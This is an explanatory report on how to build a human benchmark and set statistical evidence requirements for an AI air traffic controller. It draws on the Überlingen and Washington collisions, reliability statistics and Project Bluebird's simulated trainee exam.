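Air traffic control has better records than driving because radar and radio recordings cover nearly everything a controller does. Authorities use these recordings to count events of different severity.

Accidents are the most serious failures and the rarest. The Washington collision of January 2025 was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Eadicicco reports that the FAA handles more than 44,000 flights a day, or about 16 million a year. A benchmark based on collisions alone would therefore rest on a few events spread over decades.

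Losses of separation are more common, and their severity varies. If the minimum is 5 nautical miles, aircraft passing 4.8 miles apart and aircraft passing half a mile apart each count as one loss. European authorities therefore grade incidents by severity, from those with no effect on safety to serious ones in which a collision nearly happened.

A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway but should not be. The FAA grades incursions by severity, from A (a collision was narrowly avoided) to D (there was no immediate danger). It also records whether a controller, a pilot, or a driver or pedestrian caused the incursion. Pilots cause most incursions, so the total is a poor measure of controllers' reliability.

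Authorities also set limits on acceptable risk, called target levels of safety. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, uses 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in 200 million hours, when it plans how far apart aircraft should fly en route. This limit applies separately to collisions along the route, across it and vertically. A Eurocontrol safety rule set a maximum of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or one in about 65 million hours, counting only accidents to which air traffic management directly contributes.

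If flights average two hours, 16 million flights a year would produce 32 million flight hours. At that volume, the ICAO figure would allow one fatal accident of each type about every six years, and the Eurocontrol figure would allow one accident about every two years. Both targets cover procedures and equipment as well as people, and they set the risk that planners will tolerate rather than measure how often controllers make mistakes.

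### Why the counts are not controller error rates

After the Washington collision, the NTSB collected several counts of close encounters around Reagan National Airport, and Homendy gave them to Congress. The counts cover different periods and measure different things.

| Source | Event | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close call between a helicopter and an airplane | About 1.5 |
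| Radar data for two helicopter routes | Helicopter within 500 feet of an airplane | 5.6 |
| Ground receivers | TCAS telling a pilot to climb or descend | About 15 |
| Radar data for two helicopter routes | Helicopter within 1,000 feet of an airplane | 65.6 |
| The FAA's automatic risk detection | Helicopter and airplane within 1 nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

The highest figure is 260 times the lowest. Pilots may not notice a close encounter, or may not think it worth reporting, so the number they report is a minimum. The 390 automatic detections can't all be counted as mistakes, because in many of them a pilot had probably agreed to stay clear of the other aircraft by eye, which the rules allowed. To calculate a controller error rate from these figures, someone would have to decide which encounters a controller should have prevented, and that requires more information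 than the distances between aircraft.

The denominators also need checking. The NTSB counted 348 encounters within 500 feet between January 2018 and February 2025. That is an average of 4.0 a month over 86 months, but the published average is 5.6, which corresponds to only about 62 months of data. Some months may have had no usable records.

Human reviewers can also lower a count by how they classify events. The FAA's software produced 874 reports of possible risk around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The agency's staff classified none of them as a near collision, though pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. Homendy told Congress that the reviewers had largely looked at whether people followed the rules instead of how dangerous the encounter was.

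Better detection raises the recorded incident rate. Suppose 100 losses of separation happen every year and air traffic controllers report 20 of them. If the authority installs software that finds 90, the recorded rate rises to four and a half times its old level without any change in safety. An AI controller that logs every loss automatically would be at the same disadvantage when compared with human controllers whose record depends on voluntary reports.

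### Überlingen, 2002

Even when an accident is undisputed, it may be unclear how much of it to count against the controller. On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided over Überlingen in southern Germany while under the control of the air traffic center in Zurich. In its *Investigation Report on the Überlingen aircraft accident* (2004), the Swiss Federal Council put the death toll at 71 and accepted that people in Switzerland had made some of the errors.

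Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, pieced together the events of that night from the report of the BFU, the German accident investigator. Two controllers were on duty, but one had gone to rest in the lounge, leaving the other to work as radar controller, planner and supervisor. Technicians were upgrading the computer system that processed flight plans, so the controller was partly relying on paper strips, which did not show the conflict.

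The controller cleared the Boeing to climb to 36,000 feet, and it reached that level just before 21:30. About 20 seconds later, the Tupolev's crew called him at the same level. Both aircraft were then on his frequency at the same height for most of the five minutes before they collided. He noticed too late to keep them properly apart, and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Their collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, but they followed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS instruction and also descended.

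The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction. It also named three underlying causes. International rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Managers at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, had failed to keep every open workstation staffed and had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* described Skyguide as the party the report criticised most widely.

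The controller's late reaction is one of the five causes on the BFU's list, or one of two immediate causes, but that doesn't make him responsible for 20% or 50% of the accident. The BFU could have split or merged items on the list without changing what happened. Johnson used a better test. He asked, for each event, whether the accident could have been avoided without it. An earlier instruction from the controller would have prevented the collision. So would a climb by the Tupolev's crew, and probably a second controller at the next workstation. Each of these three factors passes the test in full, so their shares add up to far more than 100%.

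### Washington, 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with American Airlines flight 5342 about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The helicopter was following a published route down the Potomac River. The airliner was approaching runway 1 from the south when the tower controller asked its crew to use runway 33 instead, which took it across the helicopter route.

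About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner. The instructor on board answered almost at once that he had it in sight and would stay clear of it, and the controller agreed. Five airplanes were approaching from the south, each visible only as a point of light, and the NTSB concluded that the instructor probably picked the wrong one. The controller turned to other traffic, and he and the pilots on his frequency made 29 transmissions in those two minutes.

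About 20 seconds before the collision, with an alarm sounding in the tower, the controller asked whether the helicopter crew could see the airliner and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter was pressing a microphone switch, which blocked part of that instruction. Homendy described failures in each of the layers of protection that followed.

| Layer | What went wrong | Who was responsible for it |
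|---|---|---|
| Route design | A helicopter on the route could pass about 75 feet below an airliner landing on runway 33 | FAA |
| Altitude | The altimeter probably read 100 feet too low; the collision was at 278 feet, above the route's limit of 200 | Army and FAA |
| Looking out | The instructor probably watched the wrong airplane | Helicopter crew |
| Staffing | One controller handled both airplanes and helicopters, although others were available | Tower supervisor |
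| Control | The controller never warned the airliner, and his last call did not tell the helicopter where it was | Controller |
| Assistance | The assistant was writing notes instead of watching the traffic | Assistant controller |
| Collision warning | TCAS warned the airliner's crew of traffic, but its design blocks orders to climb or descend so near the ground | Equipment standards |
| Safety monitoring | Managers rejected controllers' proposals to move the route and did not act on close-call data | FAA |

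The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the route and the FAA's failure to review it. It lists controller performance later, as a result of high workload and combined positions. AVweb's *NTSB DCA Midair Collision Was Preventable* quotes Homendy as calling human error "a consequence, not a cause". This makes sense for preventing accidents, because a new controller in the same tower would face the same route and workload, but it goes too far for comparing controllers with each other or with an AI. The NTSB also found that a standard safety alert, giving the other aircraft's position and a definite instruction, could have let either crew avoid the collision, and some controllers would have given one.

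How many would have done so in time is a separate question. The controller spoke less than 2 seconds after the recordings picked up the alarm, so he was not slow at that point. In a study that Homendy cites, expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to detect an abnormal event, depending on the type of event. An AI watching every aircraft continuously might have detected the conflict much earlier, but would still have had to get a usable instruction through a poor radio link.

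MeriTalk reported that the FAA accepted responsibility for the collision in a December 2025 court filing, but the FAA both designed the route and employed the controller, so legal responsibility doesn't provide the missing percentage either. Anyone using these two collisions to measure controllers therefore has to decide whether to count every accident that a controller's action contributed to, which includes both, or only accidents that a controller alone caused, which includes neither.

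### Human reliability analysis

Because accidents are rare and have several causes, safety engineers also use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people fail at individual tasks. They divide an air traffic controller's job into tasks such as spotting a conflict between aircraft or checking that a pilot has repeated a clearance correctly. They then give each task a human error probability, which is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error.

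Observers in a working control room can count both failures and opportunities for failure. In an FAA study at two centers, cited by Homendy, 15% of threats, such as a pilot's wrong reply, led to an error by the controller. Only 13% of those errors reduced the margin of safety, so an authority that recorded only that 13% would have missed about seven in eight errors.

Dangerous conflicts are too rare to observe in this way, so researchers stage them in simulators. There they can vary the conditions and count a failure whenever the controller has not reacted by the time a collision becomes unavoidable. In a 1989 experiment that Homendy cites, people who had spent more than 90 minutes on the task in a simulated control room took longer to detect complex events, such as two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. But people in a simulator know they are being tested, and they may see more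 conflicts in an afternoon than in a month at work.

For tasks that nobody has measured, analysts use tables. HEART, a method that came out of the nuclear industry, starts with a basic error probability for a general type of task and increases it for bad conditions. Eurocontrol supported a version for controllers called CARA. The calculation is:

P = P₀ × [1 + a₁(m₁ − 1)] × [1 + a₂(m₂ − 1)] × …

P₀ is the basic probability, drawn from experiments, records and expert judgement. Each *m* is the largest factor by which a condition can multiply the risk, and each *a* is the analyst's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how strongly that condition applies.

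Suppose that P₀ is 0.002, that a shortage of time can multiply the risk by up to 11, and that a confusing display can multiply it by up to 3. An analyst who rates the time shortage at 0.2 and the display at 0.5 gets 0.002 × 3 × 2 = 0.012, or 1.2%. Another analyst who gives the display the same rating but rates the time shortage at 0.6 gets 0.002 × 7 × 2 = 0.028, or 2.8%, which is more than twice the first result.

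Analysts also have to decide how closely people's failures are linked. If a controller misses 1 conflict in 100 and an assistant independently misses 1 in 10, together they miss 1 in 1,000. In Washington, however, the same heavy traffic occupied both. If the assistant misses half the conflicts the controller misses, the pair misses 1 in 200.

These methods can help find the weakest part of an operation, but they are a poor basis for a human benchmark because whether an AI passes could depend on one analyst's opinion of how rushed the controllers were.

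### From an incident count to a human benchmark

A better benchmark comes from correcting event records one step at a time. In this example, whose figures are all invented, an authority has a year of records from a region where controllers handled 500,000 flight hours and 48,000 conflicts.

| Step | Losses of separation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count the reports that staff filed | 48 | 9.6 per 100,000 flight hours |
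| Add losses that only radar replay reveals | 240 | 48 per 100,000 flight hours |
| Remove radar faults and cases where a smaller minimum applied | 192 | 38.4 per 100,000 flight hours |
| Keep those to which a controller contributed | 96 | 19.2 per 100,000 flight hours |
| Divide by conflicts instead of flight hours | 96 | 2.0 per 1,000 conflicts |
| Adjust to the traffic in the AI's trial | – | 1.5 per 1,000 conflicts |
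| Estimate the rate for rested controllers only | – | 1.25 per 1,000 conflicts |

The human rate needs a traffic adjustment because half of the human controllers' conflicts came in busy periods, when they had 3 losses per 1,000 conflicts, compared with 1 per 1,000 in quiet periods. Only a quarter of the conflicts in the AI's trial came in busy periods, so the human rate for the same mix of traffic is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 per 1,000. For the last step, suppose tired controllers handled a tenth of the conflicts and had three times the rested controllers' rate. The overall rate is then 1.2 times the rested rate, so the rested rate is 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25 per 1,000.

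Suppose the AI had 1.4 losses per 1,000 conflicts, found by the same radar replay and judged by the same rules. It looks 40% worse than people if their rate comes from the 48 filed reports (1.0 per 1,000 conflicts), but 30% better if their rate is 2.0. Once the traffic is matched, its advantage shrinks to 7%, and it is 12% worse than rested controllers.

The rule for assigning causes can matter more than any other step. If reviewers kept only the losses for which a controller was the sole cause, the count might drop from 96 to 32, and every human rate calculated from it would fall by two-thirds. The AI's losses would have to go through the same review, preferably by people who did not know whether a human or the AI had been in control.

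The human figures already include the help of colleagues and alarms, since a conflict that somebody caught in time never became a loss. The AI's figure of 1.4 losses per 1,000 conflicts may include similar help. If a human safety controller prevented another 0.5 losses per 1,000 during the trial, the AI alone would have had 1.9, which is worse than the human team's 1.5. The 1.4 figure would then be a fair basis for approval only if the authority intends to keep that safety controller in place, with the same attention and power to intervene.

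## Calculating how much error-free operation is enough

An error-free record supports an AI controller only if a worse controller would have been unlikely to produce it. Suppose an AI air traffic controller resolves 300 conflicts without a loss of separation, in traffic where human controllers lose separation in 1.5 of every 1,000 conflicts. The human controllers would have had a 64% chance of the same record (0.9985^300).

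### The zero-failure bound

If a system fails in a proportion *p* of independent trials, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester can raise *p* until this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still compatible with the data at that confidence level. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. For 300 clean conflicts, the bound is 1%, or 10 per 1,000, nearly seven times the human rate. The AI would need 2,000 clean conflicts to lower the bound to 1.5 per 1,000.

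The 95% means that a system at the bound has a 5% chance of passing the test, not that a system that has passed has a 95% chance of being better than the bound. Suppose 90 of every 100 candidate systems are at the bound and the other 10 never fail. On average, about 4.5 of the 90 will pass along with all of the 10, so almost a third of the systems that pass will be no better than the bound. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that these two kinds of confidence have very different meanings, though people base decisions on both.

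The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. At a rate of *r* failures an hour, the chance of no failure in *t* hours is e^(−*rt*), so the bound on *r* is 3/*t*. The exam that Carvell and colleagues adapted for AI controllers has three 30-minute exercises, which total 1.5 hours. Completing them without a loss of separation therefore rules out only rates above about 2 losses an hour. A program that averages one loss an hour would still have a 22% chance of completing the exam without one.

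*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The same test would take 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015, and Waymo, which took over the project, has since driven much further.

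Critical systems on airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this is less extreme than it sounds, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Showing by testing that a system meets this requirement would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one unit. Showing that a system meets ICAO's planning limit of one fatal accident of each type in 200 million flight hours would take 600 million hours without such an accident. If American traffic amounts to 32 million flight hours a year, an AI controlling all of it would need almost 19 years to reach that total.

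All these figures assume independent trials. Replaying the same 100 conflicts 20 times produces 2,000 results, but if the AI responds identically each time, only 100 of them are informative and the bound is 3% instead of 0.15%. Trials in real traffic are also correlated, though less strongly. An AI that handles thunderstorms badly may fail several times in one afternoon and not at all for the next month. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for such clusters by using a separate failure probability for runs that follow a failure.

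### When errors have occurred

Few systems will have a perfect record. Suppose the AI handles 5,333 conflicts, in which the human rate predicts 8 losses of separation, and has only 2. If a rate predicts μ events, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* events as e^(−μ) × μᵏ/*k*!. The chance of 2 or fewer when the rate predicts 8 is:

e⁻⁸ × (1 + 8 + 32) = 0.014

An AI that was only as good as the human controllers would therefore do this well 1.4% of the time. To find the upper bound, the tester looks for the μ that makes 2 or fewer losses a 5% event:

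e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.05

The AI had 2 losses, a quarter of the 8 that the human rate predicts. But its true rate could plausibly be high enough to predict 6.3 losses, which would make it only 21% lower than the human rate.

Every loss raises the number of conflicts needed to show that the AI is better than 1.5 per 1,000.

| Losses observed | Highest expected number still compatible | Conflicts needed |
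|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4,200 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 7,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 11,300 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. If she plans for 2,000 conflicts, sees one loss and extends the trial to 3,200, an AI no better than humans gets a second chance to pass. Its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again.

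The calculation also assumes that the human rate is known exactly. Suppose the figure of 8 came from watching human controllers handle another 5,333 conflicts and counting 8 losses. If the AI and the controllers were equally good, each of the 10 losses would be equally likely to be the AI's, and the chance of the AI having 2 or fewer would be 56/1,024, or 5.5%. That is just above the usual 5% threshold, whereas the chance was 1.4% when the human rate was treated as exact. Kalra and Paddock add that the human rate can change during a long test. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

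Small improvements are very expensive to demonstrate. For a car with a death rate 20% below the human one, Kalra and Paddock calculate that 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of showing with 95% confidence that it is safer. An 80% chance would take 11 billion miles, and if the car were 5% safer it would take 215 billion. Their formula for an 80% chance is:

*n* = *a* × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(*h* − *a*)]²

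Here *h* is the human rate and *a* is the machine's. An AI controller with 1.2 losses per 1,000 conflicts, compared with 1.5 for human controllers, would have to handle more than 80,000 conflicts before anyone could show that its rate was lower. The invented region has 48,000 conflicts a year, so the AI would have to handle all the traffic there for more than a year and a half before there was enough evidence to justify using it.

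An authority could require less evidence by using a non-inferiority test, which Kalra and Paddock mention. To pass, the machine need only be shown to be no more than slightly worse than people. Accepting an error rate up to 10% above the human one would roughly halve the number of conflicts needed in this example. That may be reasonable if the AI has other benefits, such as relieving a shortage of controllers, but the authority would have to justify the 10% margin.

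### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 examined ways to avoid these long tests and found none that worked for the lowest failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) started with a requirement of one failure per billion 10-hour missions. A program that only just met this would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, or 114 years if 10,000 copies ran at once.

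Littlewood and Strigini approached the question from the observer's side. If someone begins with no idea how reliable a program is and then watches it run for *t₀* hours without failing, they calculate the chance that it will survive another *t* hours as:

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 91% chance of running for another 100 hours without failure, a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. Anyone who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, and has no other evidence, first has to observe the program running for a billion hours without failure.

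Testers normally fix faults as they find them, but extrapolating the resulting improvement may not avoid a long wait. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after testers removed the first bug and on less than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have been good enough once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

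Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that cause rare ones. In a military-style command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

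Simulators can run faster than real time, which helps most with systems that make few decisions. For a system that makes one decision a minute, Butler and Finelli found that tests at 1,000 times normal speed would still take 19 to 66 years, depending on the program, to find the last bug they needed to find. Computers have become much faster since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests are now possible, but the result depends on whether the simulator is realistic and judges the answers correctly. For example, if simulated pilots always hear their clearances, 3 billion simulated hours will contain no blocked radio call like the one before the Washington collision.

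Engineers might also combine two programs so that one catches the other's failures, but both may fail on the same hard conflicts, as a controller and her assistant can. Suppose all the failures come from the hardest 5% of conflicts, where each program fails 20% of the time. Each program then fails in 1 conflict in 100. Both fail in 1 in 500 (0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002), compared with 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written programs did improve reliability, but by much less than they would have if failures were independent. Measuring how often both fail would require the same long test as before.

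Official guidance acknowledges this difficulty but does not resolve it. The aviation software guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method gave enough confidence, and relies on good development practice instead. They object that good practice does not show that a program has reached the required rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

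The lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Littlewood and Strigini make this point in their 2011 article because readers have often credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. For an AI controller, a trial could demonstrate a rate of 1.5 losses of separation per 1,000 conflicts, but not a rate of fatal accidents. One solution in their original paper is to design the whole operation so that it never depends on one program being almost perfect. Conflict alarms, pilots and TCAS already provide chances to catch a controller's mistakes before aircraft collide. The AI could then have a testable target, provided that those protections catch its mistakes as often as the safety calculation assumes.

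### Adding evidence from before the test

Conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with earlier evidence about a system's design. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Zhao and colleagues point out that assessors rarely know enough to specify one, and that when there are few or no failures, the details they make up can determine the result. Their method requires only a more limited statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate meets the design goal". It then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

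With no failures in *n* trials, the least favourable distribution has only two possible rates. If the system meets its goal, it only just meets it, with rate *g*. If it misses the goal, its rate is just above the acceptable limit *b*, where a bad system is hardest to detect. With θ as the prior confidence in the goal, the confidence after the test that the rate is within the limit is:

θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

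Suppose the limit is the human rate of 1.5 losses per 1,000 conflicts and the AI's designers aimed for a tenth of that, 0.15. The table shows how many conflicts the AI would have to handle without a loss to give 95% confidence that it is within the limit.

| Prior confidence in the design goal | Clean conflicts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,180 |
| 80% | 1,150 |
| 90% | 550 |

With 90% prior confidence, the test needs just over a quarter of the 2,000 conflicts required by the zero-failure bound. With 50% prior confidence, it needs slightly more than 2,000, because the evidence must also overcome the initial doubt.

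The shorter test is not enough if the initial 90% confidence was too high. An authority that should have started at 50% should be only 68% confident after 550 conflicts without a loss, but its calculation would still show 95%. The shorter test also catches fewer bad systems. An AI with 3 losses per 1,000 conflicts, twice the human rate, has a 19% chance of getting through 550 conflicts without a loss, compared with 0.25% for 2,000 conflicts.

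The prior therefore needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, checked in the same way, turned out to be safe after long use. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion. After *n* successes in *n* earlier projects, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successful AI controllers would justify a prior of 90%. Since no system in operation yet automates the controller's decisions, *n* is 0 and the formula gives 50%, for which the table shows no saving in error-free operation.

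A maker could justify more confidence by adding a simple safety program that checks every clearance and blocks any that would bring aircraft too close. Zhao and colleagues recommend this approach for driverless cars, because engineers can verify a simple program by conventional methods even when they cannot verify a neural network. The evidence would cover only failures that the simple program can prevent. The program might block a dangerous turn, but it would have nothing to check if the AI failed to notice a conflict and gave no clearance.

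When the permitted failure rate is very low, even a strong prior leaves the test impractically long. If the limit is one failure in a billion hours and the designers aimed for a tenth of that rate, 90% prior confidence that they succeeded shortens the failure-free test from 3 billion hours to 830 million, which is still about 95,000 years for one unit.

"Conservative" describes only the choice of prior. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a driverless car's safety monitor, which can fail by missing a danger or by braking for no reason. They found that if the records show that the monitor failed but not how, an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

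### Near misses as a substitute for accidents

Losses of separation are frequent enough to compare, but passengers mainly want to avoid collisions. Using one as a measure of the other relies on this relationship:

accident rate = near-miss rate × share of near misses that become accidents

In an invented example, human air traffic controllers have 100 losses of separation a year, and 1 in 10,000 becomes a collision, which makes 0.01 collisions a year. An AI handling the same traffic has 50 losses of separation a year, but 1 in 2,000 becomes a collision, which makes 0.025 collisions a year. The AI has 2.5 times as many collisions even though it has half as many losses of separation.

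The share could easily differ between people and machines. A human controller who leaves too little margin may let two aircraft pass 4.8 miles apart, but is watching both and can still correct the mistake. An AI might judge gaps very precisely but occasionally lose track of an aircraft because of a fault in its data. It would then have few losses of separation, but would not itself act to stop one from getting worse.

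Measuring what share of the AI's own losses become collisions would again require an impractical amount of operation. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need 30,000 losses without a collision. At 1.5 losses per 1,000 conflicts, that would take 20 million conflicts, or more than 400 years of traffic in the invented region.

The authority could partly check whether the share of encounters that end in collision is similar for the AI and human controllers by comparing how quickly encounters become rarer at shorter distances. Around Reagan National Airport, radar recorded helicopters within 1,000 feet of an airplane about 12 times as often as within 500 feet. If the AI's encounters fell off at least as steeply, it would be more reasonable to assume the human share for the AI. If its encounters within 500 feet were a third as common as those within 1,000,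 the authority would have a warning long before a collision. Even a good match would cover only the distances at which encounters had happened, so the authority would still be extrapolating to zero.

Developers of driverless cars have often reported disengagements, occasions when a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues accept that trends in disengagements are useful for planning, but argue against basing safety claims on them. The number might fall because the software has improved, or because drivers have become less willing to intervene. Disengagements can also differ in kind from the crashes that remain. The same difficulty would arise if the maker of a supervised AI air traffic controller counted how often a human overruled it.

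### When the software changes

The formulas above apply to one version of a system in unchanging conditions. Suppose a maker updates an AI controller every month for a year, and each version handles 1,000 conflicts without a loss. The combined 12,000 conflicts give an upper bound of 0.25 losses per 1,000, but only for the average of the twelve versions. The version now in use has handled only 1,000 conflicts, which give a bound of 3 per 1,000, twice the human rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires testers to use the same software version throughout if the results are to support a reliability claim.

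The count restarts even when an update only corrects a known fault, because the correction can introduce a new one. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. They cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where a fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. But keeping the old version is also unsafe if it has a dangerous fault, so an authority may have to accept a correction before anyone can prove that it helped.

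Evidence about an old version can count toward a new one if there is a good argument that the new version is no worse. Suppose an authority is 95% confident that the old version was within the limit and 90% confident that the update did not make it worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5% + 10%, so the authority can be at least 85% confident in the new version before testing it. After five such updates without further testing, this minimum falls to 45%. With 99% confidence in each update, it would be 90%.

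In conventional engineering, that confidence can come from changing one part and testing it separately. Littlewood and Strigini think this is convincing only when the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. Retraining a neural network can alter its response to any situation, so the maker cannot point to an unchanged part of the network. The maker can replay recorded traffic through both versions and have experienced controllers examine every clearance that differs. This gives some assurance about familiar situations, but little about rare ones missing from the recordings.

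The argument is stronger when the system has a separate safety program that stays the same. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if this program prevents most of the failures that matter, the failure rate of the whole system may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. They call this a first approximation, since an updated network could make different mistakes, including ones the safety program was not built to catch.

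Moving an unchanged AI to another sector raises the same question, because its failure rate depends on the traffic as well as the software. Zhao and colleagues treat a new environment like a new software version, with one unknown failure rate before the change and another after it. Evidence that the new sector is easier can support carrying over the AI's record from the old one. An authority would need to establish what makes a sector easy for the AI, which may differ from what makes it easy for people.

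If the argument for carrying evidence over is weak, the authority can limit how much depends on it. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping, in which a driverless car fleet starts small and grows as it accumulates safe driving. At each stage, the developers estimate the chance that the fleet will operate without failure for a limited period ahead, which requires far less evidence than a claim about the system's whole life. Similarly, an updated AI controller could begin in one sector while the previous version continued to handle the others.

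## Testing AI controllers on the trainee controllers' exam

An AI controller must be tested before an authority lets it direct real aircraft. Project Bluebird is a British partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and the University of Exeter. Its researchers have tested AI controllers, which they call agents, on a version of the first exam that human trainees take. This kind of exam could suit an opaque system because examiners judge how the candidate handles traffic and do not need to see its calculations.

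### A simulated copy of London's airspace

The agents practise and take the exam in a simulator called BluebirdDT. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a digital twin, a simulation built from data about a real system. BluebirdDT covers the 32 en route sectors of the London Area Control Centre and draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A user can replay a real day's traffic and hand one sector to an agent. The simulator then calculates how aircraft in that sector respond to the agent's clearances, while aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths.

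Controllers don't know exactly how heavy an aircraft is, how strong the wind is or how quickly a pilot will act, so the simulator varies each aircraft's speed, climb and descent within the range seen in past flights. It can also make a single best prediction. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft in this airspace, the simulator's predicted rate of descent was wrong by an average of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the industry's standard model. Even the smaller error would put an aircraft 1,000 feet from its predicted height in less than two minutes.

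The exam uses simpler traffic and takes place in Medway, a fictional sector from NATS's training college. BluebirdDT copies the college's model of how aircraft fly. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) note in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that this model leaves out the uncertainties of real flight, so a single prediction holds for an aircraft's whole path.

Instructors designed the college exercises around particular conflicts, and an inaccurate copy could remove one or create another. To check the copies' accuracy, the researchers replayed the clearances from logs of trainees' exercises at the same moments in BluebirdDT and compared the aircraft's positions every six seconds. Instructors suggested that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles laterally and 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically, half the required separation, were unlikely to alter the conflicts. Average errors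 in all 31 practice exercises were well within these limits, and Carvell and colleagues report similar results for the three exam tests.

| Exam test | Trainee runs replayed | Average lateral error | Average vertical error | Aircraft within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet | 97.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet | 92.1% |

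The researchers checked each remaining aircraft to confirm that it did not add or remove a conflict. This was sensible because the limits are generous. If two aircraft were each off by 2.5 nautical miles in opposite directions, the distance between them could be wrong by 5 nautical miles, enough to hide a conflict.

The check shows that BluebirdDT matches the college simulator, but not that it matches real traffic. Keane and colleagues have set out the evidence they would need to show both, and say they do not yet claim to have provided all of it.

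### Machine Basic Training

Human trainees spend five months on the Basic course. They have lessons on subjects such as weather and aviation law, and control about 30 simulated exercises while someone plays the pilots. The researchers adapted the practical part for agents with the help of controllers and instructors, and called the result Machine Basic Training. It has four steps:

1. Developers run their agent on about 30 practice exercises of increasing difficulty, as often as they like. Instructors can comment on what it does.
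2. The agent controls traffic in three 30-minute tests that the researchers have kept out of the practice set.
3. An instructor watches each test, grades each area of competence on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report giving the evidence.
4. A certified assessor reads the reports together and marks each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent passes only if every area is satisfactory.

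The exam has no fixed pass mark. A candidate will probably not fail for a small, isolated error, but may fail for repeating one, because repetition suggests a flaw in technique.

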